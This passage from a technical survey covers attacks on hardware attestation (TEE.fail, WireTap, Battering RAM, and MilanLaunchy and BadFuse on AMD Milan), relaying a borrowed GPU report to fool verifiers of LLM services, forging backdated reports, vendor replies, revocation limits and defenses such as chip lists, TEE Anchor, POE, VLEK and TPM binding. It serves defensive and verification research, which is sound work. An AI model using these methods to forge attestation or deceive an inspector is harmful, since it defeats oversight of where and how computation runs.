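Chuang and colleagues tried TEE.fail on deployed applications, including BuilderNet, a network in the Ethereum ecosystem whose operators assemble pending transactions into blocks. The network handles millions of dollars in value each month. It uses TDX to prevent front-running, in which operators read transactions early and place their own trades ahead of them.

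The researchers showed that an operator with a forged quote could obtain the network's configuration secrets and front-run undetected. They tested this on a non-production instance.

They already had a PCK and could have joined Secret Network with a forged quote, as in WireTap. Instead, they left attestation alone and used the interposer on Secret Network's own enclave to read the private key that protects the master key when a machine receives it. This gave them the master key for the whole network. Better protection for Intel's enclaves would therefore not have been enough, since an application's own keys pass over the same bus.

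### The borrowed GPU report

The forged TDX quotes also undermined Nvidia's attestation. The researchers tested this on dstack, Phala's software kit for running ordinary applications in TDX virtual machines. The applications they attacked included a front end for a large language model and a host for programming notebooks. A user of the language model receives a TDX quote for the virtual machine and an Nvidia report for the GPU, which together are supposed to show that nobody else can read the user's prompts or alter the answers.

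The weak point is the connection between the two reports, which a genuine confidential VM is supposed to check. With a stolen PCK, an attacker can forge a quote for a VM that doesn't exist, so nothing checks that the GPU is in the attacker's own computer. The attacker can then obtain a genuine report from a confidential GPU in another computer and present it as their own.

This is a relay attack, and it did not require an Nvidia key. If the user sends a nonce to ensure that the GPU report is fresh, an attacker who can request reports from the distant GPU can forward the nonce to it. Nvidia's signatures are all valid, and the report accurately describes a GPU other than the one doing the work.

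Both applications still passed Nvidia's attestation when Chuang and colleagues ran them without TEE protection. The operator could read what users typed. The researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that they could also return incorrect output. An AI verifier that depended on these two reports could be deceived in the same way.

### The manufacturers' replies

Intel and AMD did not dispute the results, but they continued to exclude physical attacks, and neither announced a fix. In its *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel accepts that the attack extends to fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and to Xeon 6, a wider range than the researchers had tested. CyberInsider reported that the researchers notified Intel, AMD and Nvidia between April and August 2025, and that all three acknowledged the findings.

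The replies describe the product fairly, at least for a customer of a large cloud company. The Ritual engineer describes guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control at Google's data centres. An intruder would have to get an interposer past all of them and fit it to a running system, probably with help from several people. The Hacker News found no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research.

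But the blockchain networks let anyone join with a server at home, where a data centre's guards offer no protection. They used attestation so that they would not have to trust the server's owner. Since the disclosure, several networks have begun to add checks on where a machine is or who owns it.

Intel suggests an optional memory integrity mode against Battering RAM, available on fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 with P-cores. The mode stores a short authentication code with each 64 bytes of memory, and the code no longer matches if an attacker alters the data. But *Secure Scattered Memory* points out that such a code can't by itself detect old data that an attacker restores together with its old code.

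The integrity mode does not stop WireTap or TEE.fail. *TME-Box* (2024) explains that the mode adds an integrity code but still encrypts with AES-XTS, so equal data gives equal ciphertext. The code can only detect changes to the data, and an attacker who only reads the memory bus makes none.

### What could protect the keys

SecurityWeek listed several software changes suggested by the WireTap researchers. One is to include enough randomness in every encrypted block. If a program filled half of each 16-byte block with fresh random bits, the same value would almost never produce the same ciphertext twice, but the data would take up twice as much memory. The Hacker News reported that countermeasures of this kind against TEE.fail would probably be expensive.

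Another suggestion is to encrypt the signature inside the quote. The formula for d needs s as well as k, so an attacker who learns k but can't see the signature can't compute d. But if any relying party can decrypt the signature, the attacker could pose as one, request a quote from his own server and decrypt it.

The researchers also proposed a faster memory bus, which would make its traffic harder to record. TEE.fail weakens the case for this defense, because it recorded DDR5 traffic with cheap, outdated instruments.

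A lasting fix would require giving up deterministic encryption, which Intel has told the researchers it can't do on current processors with a microcode update. In their 2026 security conference paper on TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues still treat encryption that both varies over time and covers a server's full memory as a problem for further research. They expect interposers to remain a threat for the foreseeable future. In their replies to the attack, neither Intel nor AMD announced a processor that encrypts memory differently.

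Researchers have proposed designs that might do better. *Secure Scattered Memory* proposes replacing conventional memory encryption with a technique that splits a secret into shares. It reports protection against replayed data, with performance about 10 per cent lower than with AES-XTS. Manufacturers would have to build such a design into new chips, so servers already in use would keep the old encryption.

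## AMD Milan, 2026: the root secret extracted by software

Memory-bus attacks and the 2021 glitching attack on AMD's secure processor both require opening the server. In May 2026, Shen and Qin, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, published an attack that gets the same secrets from an EPYC Milan processor by software alone. Their MilanLaunchy method runs the attacker's code on the secure processor, but only under old firmware, whose keys a careful relying party already rejects. A second method, BadFuse, uses that code to obtain the root seed, from which the attacker can compute the attestation key for any firmware version.

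### MilanLaunchy

AMD used to ship some of the secure processor's firmware in encrypted form. At start-up the permanent boot code checks AMD's signature on this firmware and decrypts it. It matters a great deal whether the signature vouches for the firmware before or after decryption, and Shen and Qin found that AMD's practice varied:

| Generation | What AMD vouches for | If someone changes the decryption key |
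|---|---|---|
| Zen 1 | The decrypted firmware | The signature check fails |
| Zen 3 (Milan) | The encrypted firmware only | The signature check passes, and the secure processor runs the altered result |
| Zen 4 and Zen 5 | The encrypted firmware and a hash of the decrypted firmware | The hash check fails |

The server's owner can change the decryption key because it sits in the motherboard's flash chip, next to the firmware. Milan protects the key with a message authentication code, the kind of check that AMD misused in EntrySign. The same secret is used to verify and produce these codes, and it is identical in every Milan chip. An attacker who extracts it from one chip can make any Milan processor decrypt genuine AMD firmware with the wrong key. The result is mostly gibberish, but the attacker can choose a key that makes it lead the secure processor to the attacker's own code.

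Shawn Hoffman, a security researcher at Microsoft, had reported the flaw to AMD years earlier. AMD (2021) listed only third-generation EPYC as affected, rated the flaw's severity 6.9 out of 10, and warned that an attacker with physical access or high privileges could use it to undermine attestation. NVD's *CVE-2021-26315 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, adds only that the boot code does too little to check the decrypted image. Shen and Qin had to work out the rest from the firmware, and they say that nobody had exploited the flaw before.

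The modified firmware completes the normal start-up, so the server's usual operating system still runs and can read any secrets the firmware has extracted. Fault injection tends to leave the start-up unfinished, and an attacker may need extra equipment to get the secrets out.

### What the 2021 fix achieved

AMD fixed the flaw by no longer encrypting Milan's firmware and by raising the bootloader's SVN. It could not change the boot code, and Milan cannot reject an old bootloader that AMD signed. The owner of a fully updated server can therefore reinstall the old firmware and run MilanLaunchy at any time.

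This alone would hardly matter, because the versioned key limits the attacker to SVNs that a careful inspector rejects. Shen and Qin agree that the fix works cryptographically.

### BadFuse

The versioned key protects newer versions only while the root seed stays secret. Milan keeps the seed in fuses, which are bits that can change from 0 to 1 but never back. AMD's boot code reads the seed at start-up and then closes a hardware latch to block further reads of the fuses until the power goes off. When Shen and Qin tried to read the fuses after the latch closed, they got only zeros.

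The latch, however, has no effect on the separate circuit that burns fuses. The bootloader contains a function for burning fuses because server makers may want to tie a processor permanently to their own start-up firmware. The researchers found that this function could also burn the fuses that hold the secrets. They couldn't tell whether Milan lacks write protection for these fuses or has it off by default.

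Shen and Qin found two ways for an attacker who can write to a secret but not read it to do more than destroy it. The first is to burn in the hash of a new public key, so that the boot code trusts that key instead of AMD's. The attacker's own firmware can then claim SVN 255 and receive the same secrets as in the glitching attack. The second is to deduce the seed by altering its fuses and observing whether the attestation key changes.

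Both ways alter the chip permanently. After the seed's fuses are altered, the chip's seed no longer matches AMD's record, so its own reports should stop matching AMD's certificates. The researchers don't discuss this consequence. It would inconvenience a cloud company that wanted to keep the server in honest use, but it would not stop a forger, who has the original seed and can sign the reports himself. A remote inspector sees only those reports, so she would not notice that the chip had changed.

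### No access to the hardware needed

The attacker needs full control of the server's software and the ability to rewrite its flash chip. Most servers have a management controller, a small extra computer that lets administrators do such things remotely, and Shen and Qin used the one on their test board. Some server makers lock the processor to start-up firmware they have signed, but MilanLaunchy bypasses this lock, and most motherboard makers don't enable it.

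AMD's published threat model covers such an attacker. In 2021 AMD could answer that glitching was not a remote attack, but it cannot say the same of this one. Guards and cameras at a data centre do not stop a dishonest administrator working from home or an intruder who has taken over the management network.

The move to a software attack matters less for a company that hosts an inspector's verifier, since that company could already have glitched its own servers. But a software attack is easier to repeat on many machines, and it leaves no microcontroller in the case for a visiting inspector to find.

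### One generation, and one chip at a time

Shen and Qin ran their experiments on EPYC 7413 processors, which belong to the Milan generation, and limit their claims to that generation. MilanLaunchy fails on Zen 4 and Zen 5 because those chips check a hash of the decrypted firmware. BadFuse is harder to rule out there because it needs only a way to run code on the secure processor, and the researchers do not report whether later chips leave their fuses writable.

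The question matters because the secure-processor flaws that AMD patched in late 2025, which Shen also reported, affect Milan and both later generations. Attackers can also use software to forge reports without the root seed. XCA's *Mior* (2026) does this by diverting the secure processor's memory accesses to a device the attacker controls. Firmware updates can stop attacks of that kind, however.

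The other limit is that each chip has its own root seed, so an attacker has to carry out BadFuse separately on each chip they want to impersonate, even though the secret behind MilanLaunchy works on every Milan processor. A company that wants to deceive an inspector about one declared server needs only one extraction.

This limit may be weaker for some cloud companies. Asad and colleagues explain that a company can avoid identifying individual chips in its reports by having them signed with a different key, the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK), whose certificate omits the chip's identifier. AMD keeps the seeds for these keys, but Shen and Qin note that the VLEK reaches the server through a channel that the VCEK protects. Someone who holds a server's root seed could perhaps intercept its VLEK too and use it to forge reports that don't show which chip had leaked. The researchers do not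 say that they tried this.

### Whether the flaw is patched

AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) calls MilanLaunchy a "legacy attack" that AMD mitigated in 2021, and says it does not work on modern firmware, which for Milan means release 1.0.0.3 or later. The 2021 bulletin gave 1.0.0.4. Asad and colleagues also write that the initial vector "was patched", but they accept that the whole attack allows forged reports at any version.

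AMD's statement is true of a server while it is running modern firmware, but it gives no assurance about what the server ran last week. Suppose an inspector requires a bootloader SVN of 10, and the company's server genuinely meets this requirement. Over a weekend, the company reinstalls old firmware, extracts the root seed and puts the current firmware back. On Monday, it computes the key for SVN 10 and signs a report for a program that isn't running, and the report passes every check.

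As with glitching, raising the minimum firmware version does not exclude such forgeries. Further updates do not help the inspector either, because the company already has the root secret.

### AMD's answer

Shen and Qin sent AMD a working demonstration of MilanLaunchy on 6 January 2026. AMD asked them to keep the flaw secret until 24 February, then until 12 May, because it also affected Threadripper PRO 5000 workstation processors. These share Milan's boot code but have no versioned key, so their owners get no attestation report in which they could spot old firmware. Someone in the supply chain could plant code on such a machine before delivery. AMD advises owners to turn on any protection their machine has against changes to the flash chip. Reinstalling an official firmware image removes the planted code.

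The researchers reported BadFuse on 8 April. AMD replied on 29 April that its internal expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary on this ticket". It reasoned that this was a chain of attacks, because the attacker must first use MilanLaunchy, which relies on an already disclosed flaw. AMD's 12 May bulletin on MilanLaunchy does not mention BadFuse.

BadFuse defeats the 2021 fix that AMD relies on to make it harmless. AMD is right that BadFuse works only once the attacker's code is running on the secure processor, and the researchers confirmed this to AMD. But the 2021 fix does not stop attackers from running that code. It makes the stolen keys useless by confining them to a version that relying parties can reject, and BadFuse removes that confinement.

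Shen and Qin argue that even someone who can run arbitrary code on outdated firmware should not be able to fake the firmware version. AMD introduced the versioned key to prevent this. Milan needs that key because compromised old firmware remains a threat even after AMD discloses the flaw.

AMD could have made a better case for doing nothing by arguing that no update would help much. It can't rewrite the boot code of chips it has sold. New firmware might refuse to burn the secret fuses, but an attacker would use the old firmware. Even if some permanent setting could fix the vulnerability, a company could extract the seed before applying it. But this would be a reason to warn relying parties about Milan, and AMD's reply contains no such warning.

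AMD had used the same reasoning in an August 2024 bulletin about a flaw that might let someone who could already run code on the secure processor extract its cryptographic keys (AMD, 2024). It planned no fix for Milan or the two earlier generations, because the attacker would first have to exploit a separate firmware flaw that AMD had already fixed. In May 2026 AMD listed the unfixed key-extraction flaw as one of three that MilanLaunchy could exploit. AMD did not explain the flaw's role, but the description fits the theft of the secret that all Milan chips share.

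AMD's answer also differs from its usual one, which is that its threat model excludes physical attacks. AMD gave that reason for not fixing a physical method of memory aliasing, but it did fix the secure-processor flaws, even though the threat model excludes that attack too. It has taken no action on the software extraction from Milan, which the threat model covers.

AMD's bulletin on those patches, published on 11 August 2026, doesn't mention BadFuse or write protection for the fuses. It notes that the Milan update leaves the bootloader's SVN unchanged, so the inspector can't recognise the repair from that number. A status bit does show the repair, but a company with the root seed can forge it. Neither this bulletin nor the one from May announces that AMD has revoked any Milan certificates.

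No other team appears to have published a replication. Asad and colleagues cite the result without repeating the experiment. Shen and Qin have released their source code, which should make the attack easier to check and to misuse. In its reply, AMD disputes the need for action but does not dispute the finding.

### Protecting the fuses

Shen and Qin found two ways to the root seed, so a single lock on the seed's fuses would not be enough, and they propose several changes. They want hardware that prevents any change to those fuses after manufacture. A cheaper alternative would be to turn on checks that Milan already has but AMD left off. The chip can store error-correction data and a checksum for the seed, and it won't start if they reveal damage it can't correct. With these checks on, an attacker could change only a few bits before the chip refused to start, too few to work out the whole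 seed.

The checks would not stop an attacker who burns in his own public key, so the researchers recommend removing that option from processors that support SEV-SNP. AMD could also use the public key in deriving the secrets, so that firmware signed with the attacker's key would yield only attestation keys that AMD never certified. Deriving the secrets from a hash of the firmware, as Buhren and colleagues suggested after the glitching attack, would have a similar effect but would cause the same problem with updates.

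Most of these proposals require a new chip or new boot code. The checksum might be an exception, since fuses turn it on, but Shen and Qin do not say whether AMD could safely enable it on processors already in servers. If someone has already copied a root seed, none of these changes could remove that copy.

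## What revocation can and cannot repair in these cases

Nobody can erase a thief's copy of a chip's root seed, but relying parties can stop accepting reports from that chip, usually because the manufacturer has revoked its certificate. Revocation should exclude only that machine, whereas a TCB recovery rejects an old TCB version on every machine. Intel and Nvidia have ways to exclude a single machine, but AMD apparently does not, at least for its SEV-SNP keys.

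### Intel's lists

Intel publishes signed lists of the PCK certificates it has revoked. Intel (2020) specifies one list for servers with a single processor and another for servers with several. Each certificate covers one machine at one TCB level, and Intel offers a service that returns a machine's certificates for all levels at once. Intel would therefore have to revoke several certificates to exclude a machine completely. On servers with several processors, Intel can also refuse to issue new certificates, and it documents an error message for requests that involve a "revoked processor package".

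Intel decides which certificates go on the lists. Its specification covers their format but contains no criteria for adding a certificate.

Each revocation list has an issue date and a date for the next update. Suppose Intel issues a list on 1 June with the next update due on 1 July, then revokes a certificate on 2 June and publishes a new list early. A relying party that downloads the list every day learns of the revocation within a day of its publication. One that uses a stored copy may keep accepting the revoked certificate until 1 July, or indefinitely if its software ignores the update date.

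Stored copies are common because data-centre operators can run their own caching service, which supplies both certificates and the revocation list, according to Intel's *API Specification for PCCS*. If the company under inspection runs the cache, it can't remove an entry from a list Intel has signed, but it can keep handing out an old list, so an inspector should download the list directly from Intel.

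### AMD's lists

AMD publishes one revocation list for each product line, in the standard internet format, which identifies a certificate by its issuer and serial number. But AMD gives every VCEK certificate the serial number zero. The IETF wiki page *AMD Key Distribution Service* reproduces a Milan certificate from April 2025 with that number. An entry for serial number zero on the Milan list would therefore match the VCEK certificates of every Milan chip at every firmware version.

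Two other details in AMD's specification suggest that the revocation list is not for individual chips. The root and intermediate certificates contain the list's address, but the chip's own certificate does not. The specification also allows the root key to sign revocation lists but gives no such permission to the intermediate key, which issues the chips' certificates. AMD can therefore probably use the list to revoke the intermediate certificate, and with it a whole product line, but not an individual chip's certificate. This is an inference, because the specification does not address the question directly. It also describes no other way to revoke one chip.

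AMD generates certificates on request, so it could stop issuing them for a chip with a stolen key. But any certificate the thief had already downloaded would remain valid for up to seven years, and the relying party doesn't always fetch the certificate from AMD. Anjuna's *Verifying AMD SEV-SNP attestation in an air-gapped environment* describes storing the certificates on the server and sending them with the report, which a thief could also do.

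The relying party can keep its own list of bad chips, because the report and the certificate both contain the chip's identifier. This doesn't work for reports signed with a VLEK, whose certificate leaves the identifier out.

Sites without internet access keep a copy of AMD's revocation list. If the list can't include an individual stolen key, an old copy is no worse than a current one for detecting that key. An old copy would matter if AMD revoked a whole product line.

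### Nvidia's status checks

Nvidia's *API Documentation* describes a service that lets relying parties check the current status of the certificate for a GPU's identity key, one certificate at a time. Nvidia burns that key into the chip, so a GPU whose certificate is revoked can't generate a replacement key. If the check finds a revoked certificate in the GPU's chain, Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* advises the user to stop using the device or software and obtain a replacement.

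Nvidia decides whether to revoke. Its certificate website, Nvidia (2023), includes a page for reporting a compromise.

A relying party can include a nonce in her query to make sure that the answer is new, but the nonce is optional and the sample query in Nvidia's documentation leaves it out. Without one, a dishonest host that carries her messages could replay an answer from before the revocation for as long as her software accepts it. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* shows that the verification results include the certificate's status, the reason for any revocation and whether the nonce matched. They also include a warning if Nvidia has put the certificate on hold, so the relying party should decide in advance whether to treat that warning as a failure.

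A verifier that checks the GPU's report locally still needs Nvidia's service. Intel offers a local GPU verifier with its attestation service, but that verifier gets the certificate status from Nvidia. For sites without internet access, Nvidia offers an on-site product that stores the service's answers (*Customer-Managed Attestation*), so the status is only as recent as the last refresh.

Revocation checks would not have exposed the borrowed GPU in TEE.fail, because nobody had stolen its key and its certificate was still valid. Revoking that certificate would have stopped the GPU's owner from using it for attestation, and the attacker would still have had the stolen Intel key.

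### Revocations since the 2025 attacks

A researcher who has extracted a key can easily prove it, as Buhren and colleagues did in 2019 by giving AMD the keys they had extracted. A relying party who suspects a forgery has much weaker evidence, because she can show the manufacturer only a report with a valid signature.

It is unclear whether any manufacturer has revoked keys because of the attacks of 2025 and 2026. AMD announced no revocations in its bulletin on MilanLaunchy, but a manufacturer may have revoked the researchers' keys without announcing it. Anyone can download Intel's revocation lists, but a serial number alone doesn't show which attack led Intel to revoke a certificate.

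A user named Elod asked on Intel's forum how to recover from a TEE.fail attack and how soon relying parties would start rejecting the stolen key (*How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*). Nobody had replied by late November 2025. Elod was especially worried about second-hand processors, because a previous owner could have extracted the key months or years before the buyer installed the processor.

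### When a new version helps

The repair depends on what the attacker gained, which differs between cases. In the table, "revoking one chip" includes revoking the certificates of one Intel machine.

| Case | What the attacker gained | Does a raised SVN restore trust? | Does revoking one chip? | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow, SGAxe and ÆPIC Leak (SGX) | A machine's attestation key for the vulnerable version | Yes, once relying parties reject that version | Only if someone reports the theft | Secrets the enclaves had already leaked |
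| Firmware flaw on Naples, 2019 | The chip's permanent signing key | No, the key never changes | Only if someone reports the theft, and the chip can't get a new key | Stolen keys AMD doesn't know about |
| Voltage glitching on Milan, 2021 | One chip's keys for every version | No | It would exclude that chip, but AMD documents no way to do it | The same attack on other chips |
| BadRAM, EntrySign, RMPocalypse and Fabricked | Control over the measurement or the protected program, but no attestation key | Yes, though BadRAM also requires a check of the alias bit | Not needed | Unreliable verdicts from before the update |
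| WireTap and TEE.fail | One machine's Intel signing keys | No, if the attacker still has the machine | Only if someone reports the theft | The same attack on other servers |
| Battering RAM | Access to protected memory, which puts SGX attestation keys at risk | No | Only if someone identifies the machine | The same attack on other DDR4 servers |
| BadFuse on Milan, 2026 | One chip's root seed | No | It would exclude that chip, but AMD documents no way to do it | The same attack on other Milan chips |

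A version update restores trust only if the new version resists the attack and the root seed is still secret. The patches for SGX's software flaws met both conditions. An interposer attack leaves the root seed secret but works just as well on the new version. With BadFuse, the attacker already has the root seed, so an update can't restore trust.

For WireTap and TEE.fail, the answer in the table depends on who has the machine now. Suppose a previous owner extracted a server's PCK at version 5, then sold the server to someone who keeps it under guard. If Intel raises the version to 6, the previous owner can't compute the new PCK without the root key, and can't read it from a memory bus he can no longer access. Elod's second-hand buyer would therefore benefit from a TCB recovery, but the stolen key would keep working until Intel carried one out. Sakurai also mentions SGX Factory Reset as a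 precaution. It lets an organisation clear information that an attacker might later use to forge reports, but a reset alone would not put the old certificate on Intel's revocation list.

Revoking a single chip can work even if its root seed is stolen, because relying parties then reject every report from that chip. But the thief already has the equipment to repeat the attack, so he can get another key for little more than the price of a new processor or server.

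### Thefts that nobody reports

The manufacturer can't revoke a stolen key until someone discovers the theft. Sakurai points out that the process begins with a report to the manufacturer, which may then take time to act. An organisation that vouches for its own machines can withdraw its endorsement faster, but only once it knows about the theft.

A forged report is hard to detect from its contents, because its signature is valid and a competent key thief fills in the measurement, nonce and firmware versions that the relying party expects.

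Heavy use of a stolen key might expose the theft. One chip might appear to be in two countries on the same afternoon, or to do more work than a single server could. Relying parties would have to compare their records to notice this, and AMD's key service would not help them much. According to the IETF page, the service offers no way to list certificates, so outsiders can't search it for unusual activity. A company that forges one report a month about its own declared server would leave no such clues.

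Suppose a service accepts reports from any genuine chip in a group of 10,000, and someone has stolen one chip's key. The service doesn't know which chip is affected. The thief can sign every forgery with that key, and every forgery will pass, so the share of false reports can be much higher than one in 10,000. If each chip sends one genuine report and the thief sends 10,000 forged ones, half of all the reports are false. The service could notice that many reports from one chip if it counted them, but counting wouldn't expose a thief who needed only one forgery.

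The service doesn't know which of the 10,000 chips the thief's key came from, so it can't reject that chip alone. It must reject all 10,000, accept the risk, or narrow the group to a list of approved chips. This can continue for years if the thief does nothing to reveal which key he has.

The service may not even know whether there has been a theft. Suppose each chip independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of having a stolen key. The probability that at least one key in the group is stolen is

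1 − (1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The chance that any one chip's key has been stolen is only 0.01 per cent, but a service that accepts every genuine chip depends on the least protected of them. Nor would that figure reassure an inspector checking a declared chip that belongs to the company she suspects, because the company has the motive and opportunity to steal the key.

### Backdated reports

A stolen key also casts doubt on reports that appear to predate the theft. The SEV-SNP report fields that Asad and colleagues list do not include a date. The nonce shows that the report was made after the inspector's request, but nothing in the report shows how long after.

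Suppose an inspector sends a company a nonce in January and asks it to run the agreed verifier. The company runs something else and sends no report. In October, it extracts the root seed from its server and forges the missing report, using January's nonce, the agreed measurement and the firmware versions of that time. AMD's versioned keys don't prevent this, because anyone with the root seed can also compute the older keys.

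The certificate's date would not expose the forgery either. AMD backdates each certificate by one day, so a certificate fetched in October has an October date whether or not the January report is genuine. The best evidence against the company would be the inspector's note that no report arrived in January.

An old report is still useful as evidence if someone independent recorded it or its hash before the key was stolen. The inspector could have stored the report where the company couldn't reach it, or published a hash of it in January. A matching hash would prove that the report existed then, so nobody could have forged it with a key stolen in October.

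The inspector usually doesn't know when the thief stole the key. The date on an entry in a standard revocation list is the date of the revocation, which may be long after the theft. The safe assumption is that the thief stole the key as soon as he had access to the chip. If the suspect has owned the server from the start, this rules out every report the server has ever signed. That includes reports from before researchers published an attack, because someone else could have found the same flaws earlier. The flaws behind BadFuse, for example, were in Milan's permanent code and circuitry from the beginning.

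### Retiring a processor generation

If relying parties can't tell which keys are stolen, they can reject every chip that is vulnerable to the attack. If AMD revoked the intermediate certificate for Milan, every Milan report would fail verification for any relying party that checked an up-to-date revocation list. On newer processors, revocation would be harder to confine to one product. According to AMD's specification, Siena, another server line, uses the same root and intermediate keys as Genoa, so revoking Genoa's intermediate certificate would affect both.

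The servers would still work, but their owners could no longer use SEV-SNP attestation. In the example of 10,000 chips, 9,999 uncompromised machines would lose it because of one thief. Many Milan servers are in guarded data centres, where customers may be content to trust the cloud company. AMD would take away a feature those customers paid for, without evidence that anyone had attacked their machines.

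A relying party can also reject attestations from Milan processors without waiting for AMD, because each VCEK certificate includes the product name. A cloud customer who did this would have to move to newer servers. For an inspector who needs one verifier, the company might have to supply only a few newer servers. It would cost the company more if the verifier had to run on the same servers as its GPUs, since it might then have to replace the host servers of a whole cluster.

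This is worth the cost for an inspector who suspects the server's owner, because Shen and Qin found that MilanLaunchy doesn't work on Zen 4 or Zen 5. The newer chips are still vulnerable to some attacks by their owners, though, and AMD still refuses to address physical memory aliasing.

Intel's customers have no safer generation to move to. Intel accepts that TEE.fail extends to Xeon 6, and Sakurai considers it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for processors with stronger memory encryption. Rejecting every affected generation would mean giving up SGX and TDX attestation on current servers. An inspector who still relies on that attestation has to make sure nobody can attach an interposer to the server.

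## Tying a report to a known machine, owner or place

A remote inspector can't watch a server for interposers, but she can refuse reports from any machine that isn't held by someone she trusts. Many TEE users adopted this approach after the 2025 attacks on the memory bus. The WireTap researchers advised blockchain networks to demand more than a valid report from newcomers. According to the Ritual engineer's review, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, every network that published a response to the attacks was already doing so or began to. Secret Network, for example, admits servers in Microsoft's Azure cloud automatically, but other servers need an entry on an approved list or a vote.

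### Lists of approved chips

The simplest way to tie a report to a known machine is to keep a list of chip identifiers. The inspector verifies the report as usual, then checks that the chip identifier in it is on her list.

Suppose the verifier's list contains one AMD server, which has chip A and sits in a guarded data centre. At his own workbench, a thief has extracted the root seed of another chip, X, so he can sign anything with X's keys.

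| Key the thief uses | Identifier he writes in the report | Result |
|---|---|---|
| X's | X | The signature is valid, but X is not on the list |
| X's | A | The inspector fetches A's certificate, which contains a different public key, so the signature fails |
| A's, if he has broken A too | A | The report passes |

He might try to get the second forgery accepted by sending X's certificate with it. The signature would then be valid, so the inspector's software must also check that the report and the certificate name the same chip.

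On Intel servers, the chip's identifier is in the PCK certificate, which Intel signs, so a thief can't change it. Every quote he forges with a stolen PCK still depends on a certificate that identifies his own chip. A list of known chips would therefore have stopped the borrowed-GPU attack in TEE.fail, provided that the researchers' processor wasn't on it.

Accepting only a short list of chips also reduces the chance of accepting at least one with a stolen key. In the earlier example, that chance was 63 per cent for a service that accepted 10,000 chips. At the same risk per chip, it would be about 0.03 per cent for a list of three. This assumes that the three chips are no more likely than others to have a stolen key. If a thief has extracted the key from a listed chip, the list won't stop him, because his forged report will look the same as a genuine one.

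Someone also has to find out where each chip is. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, which several blockchain projects joined after TEE.fail, sends people to confirm that a particular provider controls a particular chip. According to Sakurai, its members vote on each new entry in a shared register. The Ritual engineer doubts that checking every processor in person can work on a large scale, and outsiders could not yet query the register at the time of his review.

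### Endorsements from the owner

Instead of keeping a list, the inspector can accept any chip that its owner has endorsed with a signature. In September 2026 Sakurai proposed TEE Anchor, which lets any organisation endorse its own machines this way. An administrator reads the chip's identifier from a report or certificate that traces back to the manufacturer, puts it in a new certificate, and signs the certificate with the organisation's key. The inspector checks the attestation report, then the organisation's certificate, and then that both contain the same identifier.

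TEE Anchor endorses the chip's identifier rather than its attestation key, because the key changes with every TCB update and the organisation would have to issue new certificates each time. The identifiers take different forms on Intel, AMD and Arm processors, but the method is the same. Sakurai tested the Arm version only in emulation because no hardware was available.

The organisation can revoke its own certificate for a server without waiting for the manufacturer if it sells the server or learns that someone has compromised it. This would be especially useful for AMD's chips, since AMD documents no way to revoke an individual chip.

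In Sakurai's tests, TEE Anchor added about 5.2 milliseconds to checking a TDX quote and 5.5 milliseconds to checking an SGX quote. Registering a machine took about 6 or 7 milliseconds of computing. These figures leave out the organisation's main work, which is tracking and guarding its servers.

Intel has a similar scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE). *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) describes an endorsement as a signed statement that a particular Intel platform belongs to a named owner. The owner or another party acting for the owner signs it, not Intel. A dishonest company could therefore put a well-known cloud provider's name in an endorsement and sign it with its own key. To catch this, the inspector needs the provider's root certificate from a source she trusts, and must check who signed the endorsement as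 well as whose name is in it.

POE uses a Platform Instance Identity, which stays the same when Intel carries out a TCB recovery but changes when the owner performs an SGX Factory Reset. This partly answers Elod, the forum user who worried about second-hand processors. If a previous owner stole a server's PCK, the buyer can reset the server and endorse only its new identity. Quotes forged with the old key still carry the old identity, so they don't match the buyer's endorsement. TEE Anchor doesn't have resettable identifiers, which Sakurai leaves to future work.

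Withdrawing an endorsement is harder under POE, which has no revocation list for single endorsements. Intel's software makes them valid for five years by default. *Mind the Gap*, an article by Flashbots, a company that runs TEE services for Ethereum, points out that a stolen server keeps its identity until someone resets it. If thieves took a server one year after its endorsement, it could pass as the owner's for another four years. The owner could revoke the signing certificate, but that would also invalidate every other endorsement signed with it. Bronk and colleagues recommend short validity periods and suggest a separate signing certificate for each fleet, so that one revocation affects fewer machines.

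POE is still new. The first tool, announced by the Intel forum moderator Benny_Intel in *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, could only extract the identifiers. By July 2026, according to Bronk and colleagues, Intel offered software to create and check endorsements. When the Ritual engineer wrote his review, owners still had to distribute endorsements separately from the quotes, and Google, which he considered well placed to adopt POE, did not sign statements identifying TDX or SEV-SNP machines as its own. Anyone could therefore run Google's published firmware on a server in a basement and get a report that looked as if it came from Google's cloud.

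### AMD's key for cloud companies

AMD's VLEK, a key that can replace a chip's own VCEK, ties a report to a cloud company. AMD keeps a separate seed for each registered company. The company requests a VLEK for a particular server and loads it there. AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) specifies an identifier for the cloud company and a separate intermediate key to sign VLEK certificates.

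A customer who accepts only reports signed with her cloud company's VLEK will reject forgeries made with a VCEK that an attacker extracted from his own chip. But she can't restrict acceptance to particular machines, because the VLEK certificate doesn't identify the chip.

Customers may not be able to choose which key signs their reports. According to AWS's *AMD SEV-SNP for Amazon EC2 instances*, Amazon's cloud uses VLEKs on servers that several customers share, and VCEKs on Dedicated Hosts, which it reserves for one customer. A VLEK report identifies the cloud company but not the chip. A customer who wants to know both would need a VCEK report, which identifies the chip but not the company, and an endorsement of that chip from Amazon.

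Sakurai reads AMD's documentation as reserving VLEKs for cloud companies, so a bank or an inspectorate with its own servers probably couldn't get one.

### A second security chip

In Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), Rezabek and colleagues combine the TEE's report with evidence from a trusted platform module (TPM). A TPM can be a separate chip on the motherboard or software that the cloud company provides for each virtual machine. As a machine starts, its TPM records hashes of the software that loads. The TPM can then sign these hashes, and the cloud company certifies that the TPM belongs to one of its machines.

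The confidential VM puts a hash of the TPM's public key in its TEE report. The inspector sends a nonce to the VM and the TPM, and receives the TEE report and a signed statement from the TPM, called a TPM quote. She checks that both are fresh and that the TPM's key matches the hash in the report. She also checks that the start-up measurements recorded by both the VM and the TPM match.

This defeats an attacker who runs the VM at home but forwards the TPM request to a server rented from a reputable cloud company. The VM's report contains the hash of the home machine's TPM key, so the rented server's TPM quote doesn't match it.

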